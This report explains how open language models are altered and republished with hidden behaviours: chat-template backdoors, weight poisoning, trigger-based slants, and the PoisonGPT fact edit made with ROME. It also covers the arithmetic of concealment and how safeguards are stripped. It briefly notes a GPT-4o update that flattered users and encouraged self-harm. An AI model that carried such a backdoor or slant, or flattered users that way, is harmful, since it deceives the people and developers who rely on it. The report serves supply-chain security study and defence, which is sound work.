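# Tampered language models published for others to use

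## How open models are altered, republished and reused

An open language model is one whose maker publishes its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights, change them and publish the result as a new model. Most people who do this want a model that is smaller or better at a particular job. But someone can also hide a harmful or misleading behaviour in a model before publishing it, and a person who downloads that copy may have no practical way to find out what changed.

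In a typical chain, a laboratory releases a model with 33 billion weights in a file of about 65 gigabytes, which is more than most home computers can hold in memory. A volunteer compresses it to about 20 gigabytes and uploads the smaller file. A software company downloads this file and uses it to build a study-help chatbot for a college. A student asks the chatbot about the French Revolution, and a week later about student loans. The file sizes in this example come from ggml-org's *Qwen3-32B-GGUF*, a download page run by the group behind the llama.cpp software. The page offers compressed copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and lists 135 such versions.

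The laboratory could tamper with the model, but it has a reputation to lose and many people study its files. The volunteer is less constrained and can retrain the model before compressing it, or edit the settings that travel in the same file, and the upload will still look like a routine conversion. An intruder who takes over the volunteer's account can do the same later by replacing a file that people already trust. The company can also alter its copy, and the student sees only a chat window. Both are downstream users, meaning people or organisations that build on or talk to a model somebody else published. Signatures give little protection after the laboratory's release. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a laboratory which signs its release vouches for the full-precision weights, while the user runs a compressed file that usually comes from somebody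 else. No signature links the compressed file to the original weights.

### From base model to derivative

The original published model is called the base model, and anything people make from it is called a derivative model. The most direct way to make a derivative is fine-tuning, or training the base model further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal questions with good answers. This shifts the weights towards whatever the examples have in common.

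Full fine-tuning can change every weight and produces a file as large as the original. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a much smaller add-on file of weight changes. For each table of weights W, the adapter stores two thin tables, U and V, whose product has the same shape as W, and the altered model uses W + UV. In the set-up that *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) describes, U starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If U has 32 columns and V has 32 rows, the adapter needs about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The maker can share the adapter alone, or add UV into W once and publish the sum as an ordinary model. The adapter's changes can then be separated from the original weights only by subtracting the base model's weights. *Pramana* (2026), a project to teach language models the methods of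 Navya-Nyaya, an Indian school of logic, was released in both forms, with the adapter alone in one download and the complete model and compressed versions of it in another.

Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one without further training, in the simplest case by averaging them. *MERGE³* (2025) explains that the models must all be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and its experiments used 27 models from the Mistral-7B family. In distillation, someone collects one model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. This transfers behaviour rather than weights, so the two models don't need to share a base model. The transferred behaviour may include habits that the person never looked for.

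Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In the scheme that Liu and Tsai describe, the software divides the weights into blocks, gives each block a scale, and replaces each weight with a small whole-number code. The restored weight is roughly the scale times the code. If a block's scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.094 gets the code 5 and is restored as 0.10. Four bits allow only 16 codes, which keeps the file small but causes rounding errors. Whoever quantizes the model also makes choices, such as which parts to keep at higher precision and which sample text to run through the model to see where rounding errors matter most. An honest conversion therefore changes nearly every weight a little, in ways that depend on who did it, so a user cannot detect tampering just by checking whether the copy's weights equal the original's.

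Nobody reliably checks that republished models work, either. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran 305 code-capable files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Seven solved six or fewer of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got identical tables of numbers, which showed that those five were faithful conversions and that the conversion itself, not tampering, had ruined the model. Since files that fail this visibly can remain in an official library, a file that works well but misbehaves on one topic would be unlikely to stand out.

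Most compressed models are distributed as GGUF files, which pack a model, usually quantized, into one file with its settings, including its chat template. A language model processes a single run of text and has no built-in way to distinguish speakers. The template is a small program that turns the conversation into that text and marks which words came from the user and which from the model. It runs before every reply, as Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, and users generally assume it only handles formatting.

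### Who makes the copies

People exchange these files on model hubs, public sites where anyone can publish and download models. The largest is Hugging Face, which reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories (a repository is a model's folder on the hub) on 26 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, a news report on the same scan, wrote that 226,310 of these held GGUF files. In April, Fogel and colleagues had put the number of GGUF repositories at about 180,000 and estimated that GGUF made up 89.5% of the hub's quantized models. If the two counts used the same definition, GGUF repositories grew by about a quarter in seven months.

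Most repositories get almost no downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year figures, attributes 99.2% of downloads to 1.5% of repositories, which would be roughly 49,000 on the November count. Somebody who uploads a tampered model and does nothing else will probably have no victims, so an attacker who gives a model away has to compete for attention like any other uploader.

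Laboratories typically release full-precision weights, Fogel and colleagues note, and community members produce the compressed (quantized) files that people actually run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's download history to show that, among the most popular models, the share of downloads going to quantized ones rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, but many others also publish quantized files. When Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, the 198 with usable files came from 61 publishers. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compared 87 quantized files of a single Alibaba model from seven uploaders, none of them Alibaba.

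Models derived from an open model can themselves be modified and republished. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen are its direct children, five of them fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, and the remaining 128 models descend from those two. An alteration in either could in principle have passed to a large part of the family without anyone touching IBM's files. Whether a hidden behaviour would survive that many further changes would need to be tested.

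Alibaba's Qwen models now have the largest families. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, growing by 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba's own figure, in Fortune (2026), is more than 300,000. Part of the gap may come from models whose uploaders never named a parent. Provenance, the record of who made a model, from what, and by which steps, is incomplete across the whole hub. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models had a base model listed and 7.1% had their training data listed. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) also put the share with a listed parent below 30%. Uploaders who list no parent are not necessarily concealing one, since some models have no parent and many are probably abandoned experiments. When a parent is listed, the information comes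 from the uploader. Laufer and colleagues also found that documentation pages become shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

Many uploaders openly state that they have altered a model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that, in July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safety restrictions removed. A user who wants such a model has to accept a stranger's changes to the weights, and so cannot treat a difference from the original as evidence of further tampering.

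### Code, settings and weights

The phrase "malicious model" can mean malware in a model's files, hidden instructions in its settings, or weights changed to alter its behaviour. A defence against one often does nothing against the others.

Malicious code distributed with a model is ordinary malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a loading script that downloaded data-stealing software for Windows. Such a script harms the computer as soon as somebody runs it, regardless of the model's output. In an account of its own backdoor research, Microsoft treats this as a well-understood risk for which malware scanners and normal software security are the first line of defence.

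An attacker can also hide instructions in a model's settings, which requires neither malware nor any change to the weights. The attacker usually adds a few lines to the chat template, and the model then receives an extra instruction that never appears in the chat window. The template is a program, but Düzgün notes that the common C++ runtimes execute it in a restricted engine, where the older tricks for reaching the operating system do not work. The attacks he found work by changing the model's input. Anyone who knows to open the template can see the added lines, and restoring the laboratory's own template removes them.

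Altered weights contain no comparable text to inspect. Microsoft calls this model poisoning. The model has learned during training to behave in a certain way under a certain condition, and what it learned is spread across billions of numbers. A malware scanner has nothing to match because the computer performs the same arithmetic as for any other model. Restoring the original template doesn't undo the change. The 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration altered an open model's weights to change a single fact. Attackers can also combine methods. Two of the models found in Düzgün's scan had both a Windows program at the end of the file and a template that made the model ask users to run it.

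### Measuring a hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. The trigger is the word, topic or situation that activates it. Attackers can put a backdoor in the weights or in the chat template, and the two may look identical to someone chatting with the model. Some alterations, such as a slant, have no trigger. A slant is a consistent bias in a model's answers for or against a party, idea, person or product, and it can affect every conversation on that subject.

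Researchers describe a backdoor with a few standard measures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the hidden behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs on which it appears. Utility is how well the altered model does ordinary tasks, usually measured with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions.

Suppose the volunteer in the chain above has trained the model to recommend one lender to anyone who asks about student loans, so that the topic is the trigger. A tester who knows this asks the model 200 loan questions and 1,000 other questions. The lender appears in 184 of the loan answers, an attack success rate of 92%, and in 5 of the others, a false trigger rate of 0.5%. On a general benchmark the base model scores 71.0% and the altered model 70.4%, a loss of utility that few users would notice. The tester should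 also ask the base model the loan questions, since an unaltered model may name lenders too. If the base model already recommends the same lender in 40 of the 200 answers, the 92% rate considerably overstates the effect of the tampering.

Even a false trigger rate of half a percent is enough to give the attacker away when the trigger is rare and the model has many users. If one question in a thousand is about student loans, 100,000 questions will include 100 about loans, and about 92 of the answers to those will name the lender. The other 99,900 questions will produce about 500 more recommendations by mistake. More than four in five mentions of the lender would therefore appear in answers about unrelated subjects, such as the French Revolution or quadratic equations, where a student or teacher could easily notice them.

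## Attackers who keep the altered model and attackers who give it away

The mistaken recommendations in the student-loan example matter only because the volunteer published the model. Someone who alters a model and runs it alone can tolerate any number of odd answers, since nobody else sees them. How well an attacker has to hide an alteration depends on who will use the model and what they already know about it.

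| What the attacker does | Who suffers the harm | Who bears a loss of quality | Whom the attacker must deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips a model's safeguards for private use | Outsiders, such as the targets of a fraud | The attacker | Nobody, if the weights are open |
| Openly shares or sells an "uncensored" or criminal model | Outsiders, and sometimes the users | Users who chose the model knowingly | Nobody, as far as the advertised change goes |
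| Passes off a tampered model as sound | Users, their customers and the base model's maker | Users, though the attacker may lose downloads | Users, and anyone who checks the model for them |

### Private use and open sharing

An open model's safeguards consist mostly of training to refuse dangerous requests, sometimes with a separate filter. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that anyone who has the model can switch the filter off, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. A person who does this at home deceives nobody, because no one else controls their access to the weights. If the change makes the model worse at other tasks, they can keep an unaltered copy for those.

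The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service, so it can inspect the training examples. The attacker has to get harmful examples past the maker. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, tried this with sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. OpenAI's checks caught the plain version of the attack on GPT-4o, but a stronger version got past them and cut the model's refusal rate to as low as 3.6%. Even here, the attacker only has to deceive the maker until training is finished and doesn't need to fool any later user.

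Someone who shares an uncensored model has to advertise the alteration, because it is the reason people download the model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists such models among the tools that criminals may obtain, along with others "expressly designed and advertised for malicious use". Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, which harms people who have never used the models.

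A seller of a criminal model has good reason to hide their identity, and may have to mislead a hub's moderators. The customers know roughly what they are getting and can go elsewhere if the model is poor. But they agreed only to the change they were told about. An "uncensored" model can also carry malware or a second, hidden alteration, which makes its willing users victims too.

### Passing off a tampered model as sound

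OWASP, an open-source security community known for its lists of top software risks, gives a hypothetical example of the deceptive case in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*. An attacker takes a popular open model, removes key safety features and fine-tunes it to do well at insurance work. The attacker also trains it to score highly on safety benchmarks while responding to a few narrow triggers, then publishes it on Hugging Face. Users trust the benchmark scores and adopt the model.

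The first person deceived is often a developer. According to *Model*, MITRE's entry on attacks through downloaded models, organisations most often use such models as a base for fine-tuning. The developer then passes the result on to customers, who may never learn which model it came from. Users who receive false answers may also lose trust in the original model's creators, according to PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, a copy of MITRE's record of the 2023 demonstration.

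Any loss of quality affects the users, but it also hurts the attacker, because users who notice it can switch to one of the many other copies.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) give this attacker four aims in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*. In their scenario, the attacker fine-tunes an existing model to favour or disparage some topic and publishes it on a hub. The victim wants a capable model and may check its score on a standard benchmark. The victim also suspects a backdoor and applies removal methods as a precaution, without knowing the trigger.

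The attacker's first aim is effectiveness, meaning a high attack success rate. The second is utility. The third is resistance, meaning that the backdoor still works after the victim tries to remove it. The fourth is costliness, meaning that a successful removal damages the model so badly that the victim no longer wants to use it.

A private user can ignore resistance and costliness, since nobody is trying to undo the change. They can also accept less effectiveness and utility, because they can repeat a request the altered model refuses and decide for themselves how much general ability to give up. Someone who openly shares an uncensored model needs effectiveness and utility to attract users, but has little need for resistance or costliness because those users don't want to restore the refusals.

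Whether removal damages the model probably matters less for some deceptive distributors than the list suggests. If the tampered file is just a compressed copy of a public model, a user whose removal method ruins it can download another copy from someone else. The threat of damage matters when the model offers something hard to replace, such as the insurance skills in OWASP's example.

None of the four aims is concealment as such, because the victim in this scenario is suspicious from the start. A model could meet all four and still show its slant in one ordinary chat in a hundred. Das and colleagues tested their altered models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and most stayed within five percentage points of the base model's 46%. Those scores are evidence about utility but are little guide to how the models behave in conversation. If the victim isn't yet suspicious,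 the attacker also has to keep the behaviour from appearing where it shouldn't.

### Staying close to the base model

A distributor who wants to stay hidden has to do two things at once. On triggered inputs, the altered model should produce the target behaviour. On all other inputs, it should answer as the base model would. One way to write this is as a single quantity that training tries to make small:

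total loss = (failure to show the target behaviour on triggered inputs) + λ × (distance from the base model on other inputs)

λ sets the weight of the second part. A common measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A private user can make λ small, or drop the second part and accept whatever happens.

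Das and colleagues use a version of this in one of their attacks. Their training set pairs triggered questions with slanted answers, and ordinary questions with ordinary answers from a model without the backdoor. Training on these ordinary answers pulls the altered model back towards its original behaviour on everything except the chosen topic.

The attacker may struggle to separate inputs that should trigger the altered behaviour from those that should not. A model trained to recommend a lender for student loans might also recommend it when asked about mortgages or university grants. The attacker can add ordinary training examples on these related subjects, but cannot list every question that users will ask. A broad trigger reaches more of the intended audience but also produces more answers that look out of place.

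### Why the training data no longer has to look normal

Much of the earlier research on backdoors assumed an attacker who cannot train the model and has to slip bad examples into somebody else's training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes how an attacker can do this when a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, by buying some of the listed domains and replacing the pages. Das and colleagues explain that experiments have mostly kept the poisoned share of the data at 5% or less because the people who assemble the data must not notice the bad examples.

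An attacker who runs the training has to make the finished model's behaviour look normal, but no one else inspects the training data. The attacker can poison half the data or all of it, using examples so odd that any curator would throw them out. Downstream users receive only the weights. Most uploaders don't list their training data, and one who does could name a clean dataset after training on a different one.

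This also weakens some of the evidence for defences. A removal method that works when 5% of the examples are poisoned may not work when half are, so Das and colleagues tested higher shares.

Adding more poisoned examples does not always help the attacker. A training set with only triggered examples removes the second part of the loss above, so it does not train the model to answer normally when the trigger is absent. A distributor who wants to avoid false triggers will probably include many ordinary examples, because they make the model more convincing.

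### How popularity works against concealment

Suppose a share f of ordinary chats shows the hidden behaviour. The chance that one chat does not show it is 1 − f, and the chance that n independent chats all fail to show it is (1 − f)^n. The chance that the behaviour appears at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the behaviour appears in a fraction f of chats and f is 1%, it has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 chats. An attacker who reduces f to 0.01% lowers this to about 1%, but if the model becomes popular enough for 10,000 chats, the chance is about 63% again. For small f, the chance depends almost entirely on f times the number of chats, so a hundred times as many chats cancel out a hundredfold reduction in f. A distributor who wants victims can't avoid this by keeping the model obscure, because fewer people would then use it.

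In this formula, f includes both the chats that the attacker wants to influence and the false triggers. In the student-loan example, the intended recommendations make up about 0.09% of all answers and the false triggers about 0.5%, so f is about 0.59%. The recommendation therefore has a 45% chance of appearing at least once within 100 questions and a 95% chance within 500.

Even a perfect boundary would leave the 0.09%, which the attacker doesn't want to reduce because those are the answers the attack targets. A secret phrase that ordinary users never type would keep f close to zero, but the attacker would then need a way to get the phrase into a model running on someone else's computer.

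A very small f is also hard for the attacker to confirm. If the attacker tries 10,000 ordinary chats and never sees the behaviour, f could still be around 0.03%, because a model with that f would get through 10,000 chats without showing it about one time in twenty. The same model would show the behaviour about 30 times in its first 100,000 chats.

A behaviour can appear without anyone recognising it as suspicious. A lender's name in an answer about loans may seem normal to a student, and in an answer about the French Revolution the student may just think the model is bad. If r is the chance that a person who sees the behaviour recognises it as suspicious, the chance of at least one recognition in n chats is 1 − (1 − fr)^n. When f is 1% and r is one in a thousand, this chance reaches 63% after 100,000 chats, compared with 100 if everyone who saw the behaviour recognised it.

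On average, the behaviour will appear 1/r times up to and including the first time somebody recognises it, or 1,000 times in this example, whatever the value of f. Making the behaviour rarer therefore gives the attacker more time but doesn't increase the number of chats influenced. Making it harder to recognise increases both the time and the number of chats. False triggers are especially wasteful for the attacker because each one risks recognition without reaching the intended audience.

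These calculations assume that chats are independent and equally likely to show the behaviour, which isn't true of real chats. People at a college may ask about student loans every day, while a group of programmers never does. The maker of a closed model can monitor its use through its own service, but Casper and colleagues note that nobody can do this centrally for open weights. Ten thousand people may each see one strange answer and dismiss it, although someone who saw all ten thousand would notice the pattern. The behaviour is more likely to appear in a popular model, but it is discovered only if somebody recognises it and tells others.

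### When a distributor needs little stealth

An attacker who gives a model away does not always need the tampering to stay hidden for long. If the aim is to influence people in the week before an election, discovery a month later may not matter. Discovery also does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after outside tests found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company with more than 3 million monthly downloads. OpenAI could stop offering it, but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. A hub that deletes a tampered model has the same problem, and an attacker who used a throwaway account loses little from the deletion.

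Some users also check very little. The victim described by Das and colleagues runs a benchmark and tries to remove backdoors, whereas nobody had removed the broken files from Ollama's official library. A familiar name may be enough to convince such users. In another OWASP scenario, an attacker exploits interest in WizardLM, a model that had been taken down, by publishing a fake with the same name that contains malware and backdoors. People searching for that name are unlikely to compare the fake with other models first. MITRE describes a variant in which nobody has to search for the model. An attacker re-creates a trusted account name after its owner has deleted or changed it, and software that still points to the old address fetches the attacker's files.

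A subtle slant may need the least hiding, because it can affect every relevant answer and still pass for the model's ordinary view. Even someone who measures it cannot tell from the slant alone whether it was deliberate. Bowen and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a politically balanced model but accidentally includes too much material from one side in the training data. An attacker whose slant is discovered can offer the same explanation, and if several parties have handled the model, it may be hard to establish who introduced the slant.

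Attackers who give away an altered model need to hide the change mainly when the attack takes time and would look bad if anyone noticed it. For example, a backdoor that inserts security flaws into a company's code has to go unnoticed for months by people who read the output. A slight preference for one brand of running shoe could last just as long even if everybody could see it.

### Where the official classifications put the threat

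Security bodies generally treat removing a model's safeguards separately from distributing tampered models. NIST says that both rely on "model control", the ability to change a model's weights, but lists them under different headings. The 2026 edition of OWASP's list splits the topic of tampered models between two entries. The security company Invicti gives the entry numbers in its guide to that edition, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

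| Classification | Using a model without safeguards | Passing off a tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Misuse enablement (NISTAML.04) | Supply chain attacks (NISTAML.05), in particular model poisoning (NISTAML.051) |
| MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 | Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI (AML.T0016.002) | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018); Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001) |
| OWASP, as listed by Invicti, 2026 | No dedicated entry | Supply Chain (LLM04:2026); Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) |

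NIST's description of model poisoning closely fits the deceptive distributor, since it covers attackers who exploit developers' reliance on other people's models by "offering maliciously designed models". If the model then gives answers that serve the attacker, NIST calls the result an integrity violation (NISTAML.02). NIST has no separate entry for openly sharing an uncensored model. Stripping the safeguards counts as misuse enablement, and sharing the model lets other people misuse it too.

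MITRE's ATLAS treats altering a model and publishing it as separate techniques. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Models*, which uses an older code for the publishing step, covers both entirely new models and poisoned variants of existing ones. ATLAS grades malware embedded in model files as "realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents. It grades poisoned weights as only "demonstrated", meaning that the technique has been shown to work in exercises. Changes to chat templates were also graded "demonstrated" in July, but Düzgün's November scan found such attacks on Hugging Face.

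OWASP's list covers how a tampered model reaches users under supply chain risks, and how it is made under data and model poisoning. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the supply chain entry explicitly includes third-party models, adapters and malicious replacements. The two entries now rank fourth and fifth, each one place lower than in 2025.

The lower ranks are weak evidence that the danger has receded. OWASP (2026) says it checked the new ranking against thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti, the records came from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of the 7,714 had enough detail to classify. Invicti also says the records counted for a quarter of the ranking and a vote of practitioners for the rest. A hidden alteration enters such a database only after someone recognises and reports it, so the most successful ones would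 be missing.

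## Editing a single fact: the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023

In July 2023 the security company Mithril Security published a language model it called PoisonGPT, which named Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon. The company had taken GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, and changed this one fact. It uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real name.

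Mithril's chief executive, Daniel Huynh, and his co-author Jade Hardouin described the attack in *PoisonGPT* (2023). In their scenario, a university downloads the altered copy to build a history chatbot. A student asks who first set foot on the moon and gets the false answer, then asks another question and gets a correct one. They also ran the altered model and the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that a hub could not rely on benchmarks to keep such models out.

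### How the edit works

Mithril used rank-one model editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a study of where a model stores facts. A GPT-style model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately.

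The researchers ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, once normally and once with the subject's name scrambled, which made the model likely to lose the answer. They then repeated the scrambled run, restoring one internal state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The states that mattered most were those just before the answer and those in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name. At the subject's name, the feed-forward parts contributed most of the effect.

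ROME therefore treats one table of weights in a middle feed-forward part as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that stands for a subject, such as the Space Needle. The value is the list of numbers that the table returns for that key, and it carries what the model associates with the subject. The edit makes the table return a different value for one key:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

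- W is the original table and W′ the edited one.
- k is the subject's key, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject's name.
- v is the new value. The editor searches for one that makes the model give the new answer while changing its general description of the subject as little as possible.
- C records which keys the table usually receives. It equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
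- Λ is the gap between the new value and the current one, scaled so that k returns exactly v.
- The sign ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a table.

The added term is a column times a row, so all its rows are multiples of the same row. Mathematicians call such a table rank-one, which gives the method its name.

As a two-dimensional example of the edit, let W and C both be the identity, the table that returns every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then C⁻¹k is (1, 0), the divisor is 1, and Λ is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The edited table W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

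| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), no overlap with the edited subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), partial overlap | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit changes the value of any key q by Λ times (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which measures how much q overlaps with the edited key. For (0.6, 0.8) the overlap is 0.6, so the edit unintentionally moves its value by (−0.6, 0.6). In a real model, similar subjects can pick up part of the new fact in the same way. An edit about the first man on the moon, for example, might disturb answers about other astronauts.

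C moves the spill-over from common keys to rare ones. Suppose the table has received the key (1, 0) once and the key (0, 1) four times, so that C has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, and someone edits the key (0.6, 0.8). If the editor used the identity matrix instead of C, the output for the common key (0, 1) would shift by 0.8 times the gap v − Wk. With C, it shifts by only 0.38 times the gap, but the shift for the rare key (1, 0) grows from 0.6 to 1.15 times the gap. This helps someone hide an edit, because the damage falls on subjects that users are probably less likely to ask about.

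Meng and colleagues measured spill-over on GPT-J, the model that Mithril later altered, using 2,000 false facts. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the question. This is a lenient test, since some third answer might still be more likely than either. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, the correct answer was the more likely one in 78.9% of tests, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same false facts also implanted them, but the figure for related subjects fell to 10.3%.

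The edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A student who asked PoisonGPT what Neil Armstrong was famous for might well have received the right answer.

### What Mithril showed

The ToxiGen result is weak evidence. The benchmark concerns toxicity, so a model could get every fact about space travel wrong and keep its score. The result also can't support Huynh and Hardouin's claim that the edit left other facts unaffected, and the spill-over that Meng and colleagues measured on the same model makes that claim doubtful. Mithril also did not publish a success rate for its edit over many wordings of the question.

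Still, its conclusion about benchmarks is probably right. Even a test of only factual questions would be unlikely to include the one the attacker chose. If a test of 10,000 questions did include it, the false answer would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points.

The demonstration provides less evidence about whether people would adopt such a model. As Vice reported in *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model's page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research. The page did not disclose that the model gave a false answer. A real attacker would have left out the warning too. The model had a little over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh told Vice he was "pretty sure" that the people who downloaded it knew about the alteration and wanted to study it, and nobody reported a real victim.

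The false name would not have fooled many people either. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the group's real name, so the trick depended on somebody leaving the h out of "EleutherAI". Huynh thought it highly unlikely that anyone had used the model unknowingly as a result.

Huynh and Hardouin say that Hugging Face disabled the repository because they had publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the removal is not evidence that the hub could detect tampering. They then pointed researchers to a copy under Mithril Security's own name, which is listed on the company's hub page. Huynh said that the company had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the planned upload.

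Mithril's article also promoted AICert, its forthcoming tool for proving a model's origin. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that Mithril's framing worked as an advertisement, but she agreed that the best available ways of examining models could miss important parts of their behaviour.

### Rewording, obscure facts and larger numbers

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert false statements into five open models. On Llama3-8B, a false claim about a commonplace subject appeared in 90% of answers to the direct question, up from 1% before the edit. The share was 70% when they reworded the question and 72% when they used another name for the subject. The edits worked less often on other models, and on Alpaca-7B the false claim appeared in only 45% of answers to the direct question.

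One such edit barely changed Llama3-8B's scores. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 35.8% to 35.2% on a set of everyday factual questions. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to correct a mistake in the model, the BoolQ score fell more, to 59.9%. Benchmark scores therefore could not separate malicious edits from honest ones. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also found only small changes after ROME edits to the instruction-trained version of the model.

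Someone who publishes a tampered model has to choose how well known the altered fact should be. Most people know who first walked on the moon, so almost anyone who saw PoisonGPT's answer would recognise it as wrong. A false claim about bone cells would go unnoticed for longer, but it is harder to insert reliably. For claims with rare technical terms, the success rate on Llama3-8B fell to 52% for the direct question and 29% when the question used another name for the subject. On two of the five models, obscure claims did slightly better than commonplace ones on the direct question, but all five models did much worse when the question used another name. A false fact that few people can recognise may therefore appear only when users word the question in a particular way.

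Some edited models also contradict the inserted fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) presented edited models with the inserted fact as a statement and asked whether it was true or false. The models did poorly, even though they had just been trained to give that fact as an answer. An attacker who wants a consistent falsehood needs more than a single edit, and a tester who already suspects a particular fact can look for such contradictions.

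When Chen and colleagues inserted one prejudiced sentence about women into Llama3-8B, the model became more biased in its answers about gender in general, and also about race, religion and sexual orientation. An attacker who wants to influence opinion may welcome the wider bias, but it gives users many more chances to notice that something is wrong.

ROME changes one fact at a time, whereas a later method called MEMIT can change many at once. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared the damage from the two in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and in extreme cases to more than a million, making the model useless. They barely changed LLaMA-3.2's perplexity, which rose from 9.46 to 9.59. Editing 1,000 facts with MEMIT barely affected GPT-2 XL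 (17.8 to 17.9) but raised LLaMA-3.2's perplexity a little more than ROME had (9.46 to 10.78). An attacker can measure perplexity before publishing and discard any edit that breaks the model, so the worst cases would rarely reach users.

A thousand false facts would be harder to hide than one. If each came up in one chat in 100,000, about 1% of chats would contain a false answer.

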